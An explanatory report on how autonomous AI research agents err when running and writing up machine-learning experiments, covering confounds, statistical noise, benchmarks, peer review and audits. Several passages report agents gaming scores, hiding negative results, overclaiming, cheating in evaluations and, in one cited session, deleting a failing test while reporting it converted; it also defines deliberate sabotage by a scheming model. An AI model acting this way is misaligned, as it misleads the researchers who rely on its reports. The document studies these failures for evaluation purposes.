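# Errors AI agents make when they run and record machine-learning experiments on their own

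## How an AI agent runs an experiment and records the result

A research agent is a language model with tools that plans, codes, runs and writes up experiments with little or no human help. In the machine-learning experiments covered here, which run entirely on computers, the agent changes how a model learns, measures what the changed model does, and compares it with a model without the change. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if the system, not a human, picks the next action within at least one stage of the research. This excludes a chatbot that answers single prompts from a person who directs every step.

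Automated research is older than language models. Ding and colleagues trace one line of it to the "Robot Scientist" programme and another to AutoML. Two decades ago, the Robot Scientist ran the full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics. AutoML is software that searches for good model designs and settings. Both came with a way to check their work. AutoML searched a narrow space for whatever scored best on an objective test, and the Robot Scientist logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form. A research agent can attempt far more kinds of work but usually comes with no such check, so a person has to review what it did to find out whether its result is right.

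An AI agent's language model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (also called a "harness"), gives the model a task and a list of tools, executes the command the model writes, adds the output to the session, and prompts the model for the next one. A run is one continuous attempt at a task and may take hundreds of these turns. At each turn, the model can use only what fits in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Any other information it needs must be in a file that the agent opens.

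### One experiment, from question to note

Suppose a laboratory has collected 2,000 dialogues in which an assistant admits what it does not know, and asks an agent whether training on them makes a small language model more honest. (The experiment and its numbers are invented.) OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In this example, the laboratory has already decided what to test, and the agent carries out the other five phases.

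The agent starts by choosing a way to measure honesty. It writes 500 questions about people and books that do not exist, and defines the honesty score as the percentage on which the model admits that it does not know. The agent is already assuming, without testing it, that admitting ignorance about imaginary people and books represents honesty in general, even though a model that answered "I don't know" to every question it was ever asked would score 100%.

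Next, the agent designs a contrast, a comparison of two conditions meant to show the effect of one difference between them. It trains a control model on 2,000 ordinary dialogues of similar length and compares the newly trained model with that. Comparing it with the original model would be easier, but would introduce a confound, a second difference that could explain a change in the score just as well, because the original has had no extra training of any sort. The agent also keeps the 500 questions as a held-out set, which it uses only for the final score and not for training or adjusting settings. It assumes that the two sets of dialogues differ in nothing else that matters, and that none of the 500 questions, or a near copy, is already in the training data.

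The agent then writes the code. One script trains the models. Another sends them the questions and passes each answer to a second language model, which marks it as an admission of ignorance or not. At this stage the agent takes many more things on trust, including that the data file matches its description, that borrowed software does what its function names suggest, and that the marking model can correctly classify an answer like "I'm not certain, but I believe it came out in 1962".

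Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the dialogues. A number called the seed fixes those choices, and changing it shows how much the result varies by chance. The agent runs each condition with three seeds, six training jobs in all, and watches the logs. After some hours, the session nearly fills the context window, so the scaffold replaces the earlier part with an automatic summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI offers compaction as a setting for developers, and reported that turning it on, while also retaining the model's earlier reasoning, raised GPT-5.6's scores on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. After compaction, the agent works partly from a summary of its own earlier decisions and assumes that the summary kept the details that matter.

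The three models trained on the honesty dialogues score 58, 49 and 55%, a mean of 54%. The three controls score 47, 51 and 46%, a mean of 48%. With one seed per condition, the agent could have found anything from a gain of 12 points (58 against 46) to a loss of 2 (49 against 51). With three, it finds a mean gain of 6 points. The sample variances of the two groups are 21 and 7, so the standard error of the difference is √(21/3 + 7/3), or about 3.1 points. A gain of about twice its standard error, from three seeds per condition, is only weak evidence. It also depends on bookkeeping that the agent has probably not checked, such as whether answers that the marking model failed to process were counted as zeros.

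The agent now reports, "Training on the new dialogues improves honesty by 6 points." A reader has to trust that this claim goes no further than the experiment, which tested one small model on one type of question. To check, the reader needs the artifacts, which are everything a run leaves behind besides the report, including code, logs, data files and intermediate results. Outsiders often get only some of these. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or step-by-step execution records needed to reproduce a run.

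Finally, the agent adds a line to a notes file, a text file that is kept after the session ends: "Honesty dialogues work (+6). Use by default." The agent in the next session starts with an empty context window and reads that line. The line leaves out the three seeds, the imaginary books and the standard error, so the later agent has to take the experiment on trust unless it goes back to the artifacts.

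### Metric-driven and open-ended runs

Some research tasks need much less interpretation than this one. One example is autoresearch, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the agent may edit only one file, the training script, and has one metric to improve, validation bits per byte. This is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it wasn't trained on, so lower is better. Every experiment trains for five minutes. If the result beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change; otherwise, it restores the previous version. It repeats this process indefinitely, trying a different change each time.

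Karpathy's own run made 700 experiments in 48 hours and found 20 genuine improvements, which made already optimised code 11% faster. The O'Reilly article describes a similar loop that ran overnight on one rented graphics processor. Of its 40 experiments, the agent kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. The model's validation loss, its error on text outside the training data, fell by 5.9%. A low success rate does no harm here, because a bad idea takes only five minutes to test and is discarded if the score doesn't improve. But the loop still depends on its environment working correctly. For part of that night, a code-tidying tool was changing one of the training settings, and the agent carried on without noticing.

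A metric-driven run like this produces a better script, and the agent never has to explain why a change helped. Open-ended research ends in a claim, such as "training on the new dialogues improves honesty". The honesty experiment also has a score, but it measures the trained models, and nothing in the loop checks the claim. Whether the results support the claim depends on the control group, the questions and the seeds, all of which the agent chose itself.

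Public software tends to be metric-driven. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) catalogued 139 public code repositories connected with AI-assisted research, including benchmarks and libraries as well as agents. Of these, 85 use a single number to choose between candidates, and 47 don't compare candidates. The paper also proposes that fast loops go with bounded, automatically scored work, while open-ended work needs slower and more expensive judgment. That sounds right, but the evidence is thin. None of the 17 open-ended repositories published a measured time per iteration, and two had a configured limit of under ten minutes, which would count against the pattern if limits are acceptable evidence.

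### What agents can do now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by 50% time horizon, the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. In METR's earlier results, the time horizon had doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They also say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

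People also work faster with newer models, at least when the task is to improve a measurable result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

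Models do worse when the work calls for judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The METR result is directly relevant to the honesty experiment, because writing 500 questions and deciding what counts as an honest answer is designing an evaluation.

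In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that in its own laboratory over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

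OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded with no human intervention:

| Work handed to agents | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
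| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that serves models to users | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March may not reflect ability alone. The gap between the last two rows is harder to explain this way, since both cover the same months. An agent can be reliable at one step of an experiment and poor at another, and an average over all tasks doesn't show which steps those are.

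### Inability, honest error, score-chasing and sabotage

A bad result from an agent can have four quite different causes, and people discussing AI research often confuse them. Any of the four could make the honesty experiment go wrong.

The simplest kind of failure is that the agent can't do the task. It cannot get the training script to work, or it produces a model that outputs gibberish. Such failures tend to be visible, and the success rates above mostly reflect them.

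In an honest error, the agent does the work but doesn't notice that its conclusion is wrong or lacks enough evidence. For example, it might skip the control group, compare the new model with the original, and report the gain in good faith.

Score-chasing, which many authors call "reward hacking", means raising the measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure. For example, an agent training a model to be more honest might reword the marking model's instructions until vague answers count as admissions of ignorance. This would raise the score without making the trained model any more honest.

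This report does not cover deliberate sabotage, which requires an aim that the agent conceals. For example, a model trying to prevent its successors from being trained for honesty might spoil the new dialogues so that the method appeared to fail. Researchers call this a scheming model.

An agent can produce the same tidy table of results whether it made an honest error, chased a score or sabotaged the experiment. Its written reasoning is more informative than the table alone, which can't show which of these happened. Before GPT-5 was released in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning during tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review found that the model had cheated in many cases but was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, that is, deliberately doing worse than it could. This means that frequent cheating is poor evidence of a hidden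 plan.

Some misreporting falls between honest error and score-chasing. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent updating a set of software tests failed to convert one test and deleted it. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion and added that most of the core functionality was intact, but its summary for the user listed the tests as converted, with a green tick. The summary could be called semi-honest. It wasn't an innocent mistake, because the agent had noted the deletion a few lines earlier, but the reasoning that Zhang quotes shows no plan to deceive the user. A research agent can misreport a failed training job, or a random seed that gave a poor result, in the same way.

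## How research agents are tested, and what each test can see

In Zhang's example, a reader could have found the deleted test in the session log but not in the agent's summary. Similarly, the errors revealed by tests of research agents depend on what the graders look at.

Researchers use four main kinds of test. A fixed-score benchmark sets a task with a numerical target, and a program computes the score. In blind peer review, researchers submit an agent's paper to a conference whose reviewers don't know an AI wrote it. In a newer approach, experts who have already spent months on a question grade the agent's answer to it. In an artifact audit, a person or another AI agent compares the report with the code, logs and data behind it.

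### Fixed-score benchmarks

A benchmark's designers choose the metric in advance, so they can repeat the test cheaply and compare many agents on one scale. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues list a dozen such benchmarks for AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). One of them, EXP-Bench (Kon and colleagues, 2025), has agents carry out experiments from 51 published AI papers and compares their design, code, execution and analysis with the original researchers' work.

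ResearchGym, which Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan released in February 2026, requires more invention. They took five recent papers and removed the new method from each, leaving the data, baselines and test code. The agent had to devise its own method. It beat the baseline in 1 of 15 evaluations and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

That result is now out of date. By May 2026, the company Prime Intellect was reporting that its agents had beaten the human baseline at training a small language model quickly. Benchmark designers have raised their targets in response. *Scientist World* (2026), a benchmark from November, scores an agent by how much its method improves on the one human researchers developed.

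A high score shows that a method did well on the benchmark's test, but not why it did well or whether the agent got the score legitimately. An agent that copies the answer from a task's documentation can score as well as one that solves the problem. EXP-Bench's step-by-step grading would catch some of this, but it could also penalize a sound experiment for differing from the published one.

Benchmarks also leave out much of the judgment in open-ended research, because their designers have already chosen the question and decided what counts as an answer. If the honesty experiment were a benchmark, an agent that raised the honesty score from 48% to 54% would get credit for the 6-point gain, even if admitting ignorance about imaginary books had nothing to do with honesty in general.

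### Blind peer review and the acceptance lottery

Peer review covers much that benchmarks leave out, such as whether a question is interesting and whether the conclusions follow, so some developers have submitted their agents' papers to conferences. The company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another company, Intology, got a paper by its system Zochi into the main proceedings of a leading language-technology conference, with some human help on the manuscript.

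Kirgis and colleagues argue that a paper's acceptance at a conference is weak evidence of good research, partly because it depends so much on luck. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures can be true because, if each committee accepts a quarter of all papers and rejects half of the other's choices, they disagree on an eighth plus an eighth, or a quarter, of all papers.

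A developer can also improve the odds of an acceptance by submitting many papers, because an agent can write them very cheaply. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent, a developer who submits 20 of them has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of at least one acceptance. If the developer then announces the acceptance without mentioning the other submissions, outsiders can't work out how often the system produces good research.

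*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes what happened when a team gave four research ideas to a system of six agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a paper accepted at the Agents4Science 2025 conference. If the team had reported only the accepted paper, readers would not have known about the three failures.

Reviewers may also miss errors in the work behind a paper. NeurIPS asks them to examine the core arguments but does not ask them to verify every line, and a well-written paper can still describe its code incorrectly.

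Some developers get around the shortage of human reviewers by using AI reviewers. Pfister (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, reports that automated review agents rated the system's papers higher on average than papers by humans. This result means little unless those agents can recognise good research.

### Grading by experts who have answered the question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the question better than an ordinary reviewer would. They took two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, and had an agent write its own paper on each one's central question. The human researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The human papers weren't on the web, so the agent couldn't look up their findings.

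The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona", its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy falls, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

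Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of API credit to pay for the model, further credit for graphics processors, and full access to a virtual machine and the web. The deadline was five days, which the team extended to six after both agents had submitted drafts that they themselves rated below the acceptance threshold. The team also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite, so the agents had slightly more help than a fully autonomous system would get. The human researchers still rejected both papers:

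| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged rented graphics processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome. In a survey before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

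Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out what went wrong after that, and identified five failure modes. The agents had poor judgment about what publishable research requires, and dropped promising hypotheses after testing them on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets. They were uncreative when an experiment ran into trouble. When AI reviewers repeatedly criticised their research designs, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.

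The agents also failed to backtrack effectively. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both agents also managed resources poorly, finishing with more than half of their API credit unspent. They drifted from their instructions as the runs went on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

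These failures might have come from OpenClaw or from Opus 4.8 in particular. To check, the team repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, with the same limits on time and API credit. The new agent found and used a dataset with natural shifts, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on synthetic ones. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no novel contribution. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues count this as the same failure of resource management, but the Opus agents had spent too little, so the repeat is slightly weaker confirmation than their description suggests.

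The study's main weakness is that it covers only two papers, which is enough to show that these failures happen but not how often. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach to the question, and co-authored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Such bias could shift a grade by a point or so, but is unlikely to turn an acceptable paper into a 1 out of 6.

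A more important limitation is that the agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative claim. The models tested are also out of date. Even at the time, the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The team planned a follow-up with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a larger set of papers.

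Expert graders are in a good position to spot an experiment that doesn't answer the question or a "new" method that already exists. They are less likely to notice a mismatch between the paper and its code, because they mostly grade the paper. Kirgis and colleagues therefore went through the raw model outputs and all the code the agents had saved to their repositories. They found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better.

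### Audits of everything a run leaves behind

An audit mainly checks an agent's paper against the records of its work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of wrongly attributed numbers in agents' papers, uses the agent's complete working directory for each paper, including the paper's source files, code, settings, logs and every result file, along with the verdicts of four judges. An auditor can use these to trace a number in the paper back to the file it came from. But the study doesn't rerun any agent, and without a rerun an auditor can't tell whether a correctly reported result would hold with a different random seed.

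Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 800 runs in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. Their benchmark, AutoResearchEval, appeared in August 2026 and has 100 tasks based on published papers in seven sciences. Each task describes what earlier research had found and the puzzle it left open, but not how the paper solved it. Thirty tasks have an explicit target, such as the best human result, and the other 70 give the agent no score to aim for. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task once. Each agent worked through six stages, from planning to a final review of its own report, and a run took 92 steps on average.

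Human experts read complete runs, noted every failure they saw, and grouped the failures into 45 patterns. Three experts then independently labelled 50 of the runs and sharpened the definitions over five rounds until their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Cohen's kappa is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the proportion of labels on which two judges agree and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

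An AI judge labelled all 800 runs. It was an agent that could open the files and execute code, and it had to support each finding with evidence such as a log line or an exact number. On the 50 runs that experts had also labelled, its kappa with them was 0.75. It found 80.7% of the failures the experts had marked, while a language model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, found 63.5% and had a kappa of 0.53. Fei and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the artifacts. That is plausible, but their agent judge also had a structured rubric and many steps to work in, so this access may not explain the whole difference.

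The judge recorded 12,712 hits, where a hit is one pattern found in one run. This is about 16 per run. Fei and colleagues sort the patterns into four root causes:

| Root cause | Typical failures | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific integrity and alignment | Taking shortcuts, hiding negative results, claiming too much | 33.5% |
| Grounding and faithfulness | Making claims that the code, data, logs or literature don't support | 31.0% |
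| Cognitive depth and adaptability | Searching too narrowly, reviewing passively, sticking to a failed plan | 27.6% |
| Engineering robustness | Crashes, numerical faults, trouble with files and commands | 7.9% |

The small share for engineering agrees with what Kirgis and colleagues saw, but it exaggerates how rare engineering failures are. Only seven of the 45 patterns are engineering failures, and a category with fewer patterns tends to get fewer hits. The average engineering pattern appeared in about 18% of runs, compared with about 39% for the average pattern of any other kind. By that measure, engineering failures were about half as common as the others, while the raw shares make them look one-twelfth as common. The count also weights every hit equally, so a crash that ruined a run counts the same as a missing caveat.

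The percentages may not carry over to machine-learning experiments. The tasks range from battery wear to the adoption of digital technology by small firms, and many of the agents had to generate synthetic data because they couldn't obtain real data. Each combination also attempted each task only once, under fixed limits on time and tokens.

An audit that compares an agent's report with its files won't reveal a second explanation for the result that the agent never thought of, because no file will mention it. Audits also depend on developers releasing the files, and most of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined came without the records needed to reproduce a run.

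### Do agents lack a "metacognitive loop"?

Fei and colleagues argue that all three of the larger root causes arise because agents lack a metacognitive loop, the ability to check their output against the evidence, revise it when it doesn't hold up, and question whether their method was sound. They attribute this to the language models rather than the scaffolds, because the same patterns recurred in all eight combinations.

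The most common pattern Fei and colleagues found, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then delivered the report without fixing it. They acknowledge that tight budgets may have contributed to some failures, since they didn't compare failure rates with the time or tokens remaining. But a shortage of resources can't be the whole explanation, because the two Opus agents in the shadow evaluation didn't rethink their projects either, even with plenty of credit left and dozens of critical comments from AI reviewers.

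The claim that the models are at fault is much weaker. Six of the eight models ran in the scaffold Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI. No model ran in two scaffolds, so the study can't separate the effect of a model from that of its scaffold. All eight combinations also followed the same six-stage procedure, in which the agent reviewed its report at the end but nothing forced it to act on the review. This procedure could explain why the same failures appeared in all eight. Fei and colleagues suggest that a scaffold could refuse to accept a report until the agent had fixed the flaw or withdrawn the claim. They didn't test such a scaffold, and say that whether one would help is an open question.

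The diagnosis also nearly restates the observations. If a metacognitive loop is the ability to notice flaws and correct them, saying that agents lack one doesn't explain why they leave flaws uncorrected. Their training may have rewarded finished reports more than admissions of failure, or the instruction to deliver a report may have outweighed the results of the review. These causes would call for different remedies, and researchers can't distinguish between them by counting failures.

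Fei and colleagues didn't audit any human projects, so there is no human comparison to show how much of the 82.5% is specific to AI. They contrast the agents with a human researcher who checks the numbers and repairs a broken baseline before publishing, but human researchers also overclaim and ignore awkward results.

The labels are also less certain than a kappa of 0.75 suggests. Fei and colleagues tested the judge on the same 50 runs that the experts had used to refine the definitions, so agreement may be lower on the other 750. They also have less confidence in the patterns under cognitive depth, including the one found in 82.5% of runs.

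### 936 agents compared with human researchers

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint from November 2026, compares agents with humans. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, credits it to Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors. Maier (2026) writes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories worked for twelve weeks and produced 936 studies. The project began with one laboratory, then expanded to five and later to all 35. People chose the topics and provided the computers and money, but were meant to leave the coding, bug-fixing and editing to the agents.

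About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. They shared a preprint server, reviewed one another's work and exchanged around 9,500 messages. Most of their experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so this study is closer to this report's subject than AutoResearchEval is. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

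The ledger made the numbers easy to audit. According to Maier, other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. Recomputing the numbers doesn't show whether a paper draws the right conclusion from them, though, and interpretation was far less reliable. A journal that the agents ran flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions.

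Two of Google's Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agent studies scored about 2 points higher for experimental rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans but introduced far fewer new concepts. But Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage in rigour came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. This suggests that how a laboratory organises its agents matters a great deal,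 although the first laboratory may have been unusual in other ways too. The Gemini raters saw only the text of each paper, so they couldn't check whether the code did what the paper described.

Most of the evidence on new concepts comes from one topic, continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers that major conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026. They found that 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agent studies. They also found that 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11% of the agent studies.

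These gaps are too large to dismiss, but they are confounded by selection. Conference reviewers look for novelty, so they had already filtered out many of the less original human papers, but no one had filtered the agent studies this way. The matched preprints are a fairer comparison in this respect, and they differed from the agent studies in novelty by less than half a point out of ten.

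## Confounded comparisons

Selection by conference reviewers confounded the comparison of agent studies with human papers, and research agents also introduce confounds into their own experiments. A comparison is confounded when its two conditions, or arms, differ in a second way besides the one being tested. Every number in the comparison may still be correct, but the agent makes an error when it says what caused the result.

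### Two changes, one score

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent is testing whether a new training dataset is better than the old one. A model trained briefly on the old data answers 60% of 500 test questions correctly. The agent trains another model on the new data, sees that it is still improving when the time is up, and doubles its training time. This model scores 66%, and the agent reports that the new data adds 6 points.

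Both the data and the length of training changed, so the score can't show which one helped. To find out, the agent has to train two more models, one for each combination it skipped:

| | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 60 | 65 |
| New data | 61 | 66 |

The new data adds 1 point at either training length, and longer training adds 5 points with either dataset. A laboratory that believed the agent's report might pay to replace its data, when it could have gained 5 of the 6 points by training longer on the data it already had.

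The two effects add up to the full gain here, but they don't always. If both of the missing models had scored 60, neither change alone would have affected the score, and the whole 6-point gain would have come from combining them, which statisticians call an interaction. There would then be no way to say how much of the gain came from the data.

### Noise in the same contrast

Each score in the table is an estimate from a sample of 500 questions, but the table doesn't show the uncertainty. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60% and 500 questions, this is about 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, or 3.1 points, so the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. The 6-point gain is at the edge of what chance could produce, and the 1-point effect of the data is far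 too small to detect. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take about 18,000 questions.

This calculation overstates the standard error if both models answer the same questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) points out that only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong add noise to a paired comparison. If these make up a share q of the n test questions and the true difference is d, the standard error is √((q − d²)/n). With q at 20% and d at 6 points, the standard error is 2.0 points instead of 3.1, and the gain is clearly above zero. An agent can use this formula only if it saved each model's answer to every question. For two separately trained models, q may also be higher than 20%, which would make the standard error larger.

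Neither formula accounts for the randomness of training, which made identically trained models in the honesty experiment differ by up to 9 points. Estimating the training's average effect requires more seeds, because adding questions only makes the measurements of the existing models more precise.

Repeating an experiment therefore reduces the noise in a comparison but doesn't remove a confound. After a thousand repeats, the agent would be certain of the 6-point gain but would still attribute it to the wrong cause.

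### Missing baselines and irrelevant experiments

Two other faults are easy to mistake for a confound. One is a missing baseline, which leaves the experiment with nothing suitable to compare its result with, as when an agent reports 66% for the new data and never measures the old. The other is a clean, precise comparison that doesn't test the experiment's hypothesis.

In the audit by Fei and colleagues, the AI judge found that 52.5% of the 800 runs had experiments that didn't test their hypothesis. One run concerned a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event such as a heart attack happens in two groups. The agent generated synthetic patient records labeled by whether each patient had heart disease, then compared programs that predicted the label. The records had no dates, so even accurate predictions couldn't show how quickly events happened.

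The judge found missing baselines or ablations in 46.8% of runs, with rates ranging from 36% for GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3 to 64% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. An ablation removes one component of a method and leaves the rest unchanged, to show what that component contributes. In 51.9% of runs, the agent misused statistics, for example by drawing a conclusion without any estimate of uncertainty.

None of these figures measures how often comparisons are confounded. Fei and colleagues don't list confounding separately among their 45 patterns, and they classed some confounded comparisons as missing baselines, a category they are less confident in. Ding and colleagues describe independent checks for confounds in agents' experiments as nearly absent, so a better figure may not exist yet.

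### How agents produce confounds

The most direct way for an agent to confound a comparison is to make several edits at once. Ding and colleagues describe an agent that changes a method, a dataset and a training setting together, then credits the gain to the method. They cite *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes a system that edits a published paper's code until the result beats the original.

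The risk report only partly supports the survey. It says that the system cannot establish why a change works, and that some of its successes may be luck. But its list of risks doesn't include changing several things at once. The false gains it does describe came from a task in which a program had to tell familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. The test code fed in images in batches that were either all familiar or all unfamiliar. The agent repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using the rest of its batch, which gave them information that the original method lacked. This leakage also confounds the comparison with the original method.

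Confounds can also hide in a table that looks thorough. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research skills, includes a task in which an agent has to summarise these results:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.2 |
| Baseline + A | 66.2 |
| Baseline + A + B | 67.2 |
| Baseline + A + B + C | 67.7 |

The draft is meant to show that module A provides the largest gain, but the table has only four of the eight possible combinations of the three modules. If A and B correct mostly the same mistakes, adding B first might have gained nearly 5 points. Agents often accept such results at face value, according to the benchmark's designers.

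Sometimes one model in a comparison gets better inputs than the other. In a run that Fei and colleagues examined, an agent forecasting energy demand compared a small decision-tree model with an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, but gave only the tree model the demand readings from earlier hours. In a code comment, the agent noted this difference. The tree model's error was 5.95% and the LSTM's was 48.79%, and the agent concluded that deep networks weren't necessary. Its own analysis found that the reading from one hour before was the strongest predictor.

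Unequal tuning is harder to spot. An agent may debug its own method over dozens of turns while running the baseline on default settings chosen for a different problem. In another of the audited runs, the agent tried 15 configurations of its own controller and kept the best, but did no comparable search for the baseline controller.

A comparison is also confounded when one system gets more attempts than another. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) tests its research system by removing one mechanism at a time and keeping the best of several attempts at each topic. The paper warns readers not to compare these scores with single-run results. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three attempts averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, even with no change to the method. Averages can also mislead when they leave out failed runs. Without the mechanism that repairs crashed runs, the system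 finished only six of ten topics. These tended to be the easier ones, so the average quality of the finished papers made the weakened system look better than it was.

Relying on single runs makes these problems worse, especially in a loop that keeps any change with a higher score. *PACE* (2026) tested such loops on small language models and found that the loops adopted between 13 and 21 changes per run on average. It rechecked these changes with the models' random sampling turned off and classed 72–100% of them as false improvements. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a related problem, "champion pollution", in which a lucky result becomes the current best and the agents then compare every later idea with a corrupted baseline.

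### The Personas reversal

In one of the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the main claim appears to have resulted from unequal resources. The Personas agent changed a model's weights. The main alternative is activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs.

An AI reviewer gave the agent's first draft 3 out of 10, and the agent then ran the stronger experiments the reviewer asked for. In one of them, the agent gave a competing steering method the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The human grader summarized the final paper as finding that weight changes are no better than activation steering "when capacity is matched".

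Budget is the amount of training, while capacity is how much a method can adjust, such as the number of weights it trains. In their account of the run, Kirgis and colleagues don't say which mattered more or how large the original advantage was. Either would be a confound, because the agent meant to compare two places to intervene in a model but gave one of them more budget or capacity.

The agent deserves some credit for running the decisive test itself and accepting the result. But it should have matched the budgets in its first comparison. It did so only after repeating its experiments on models of several sizes and writing a draft.

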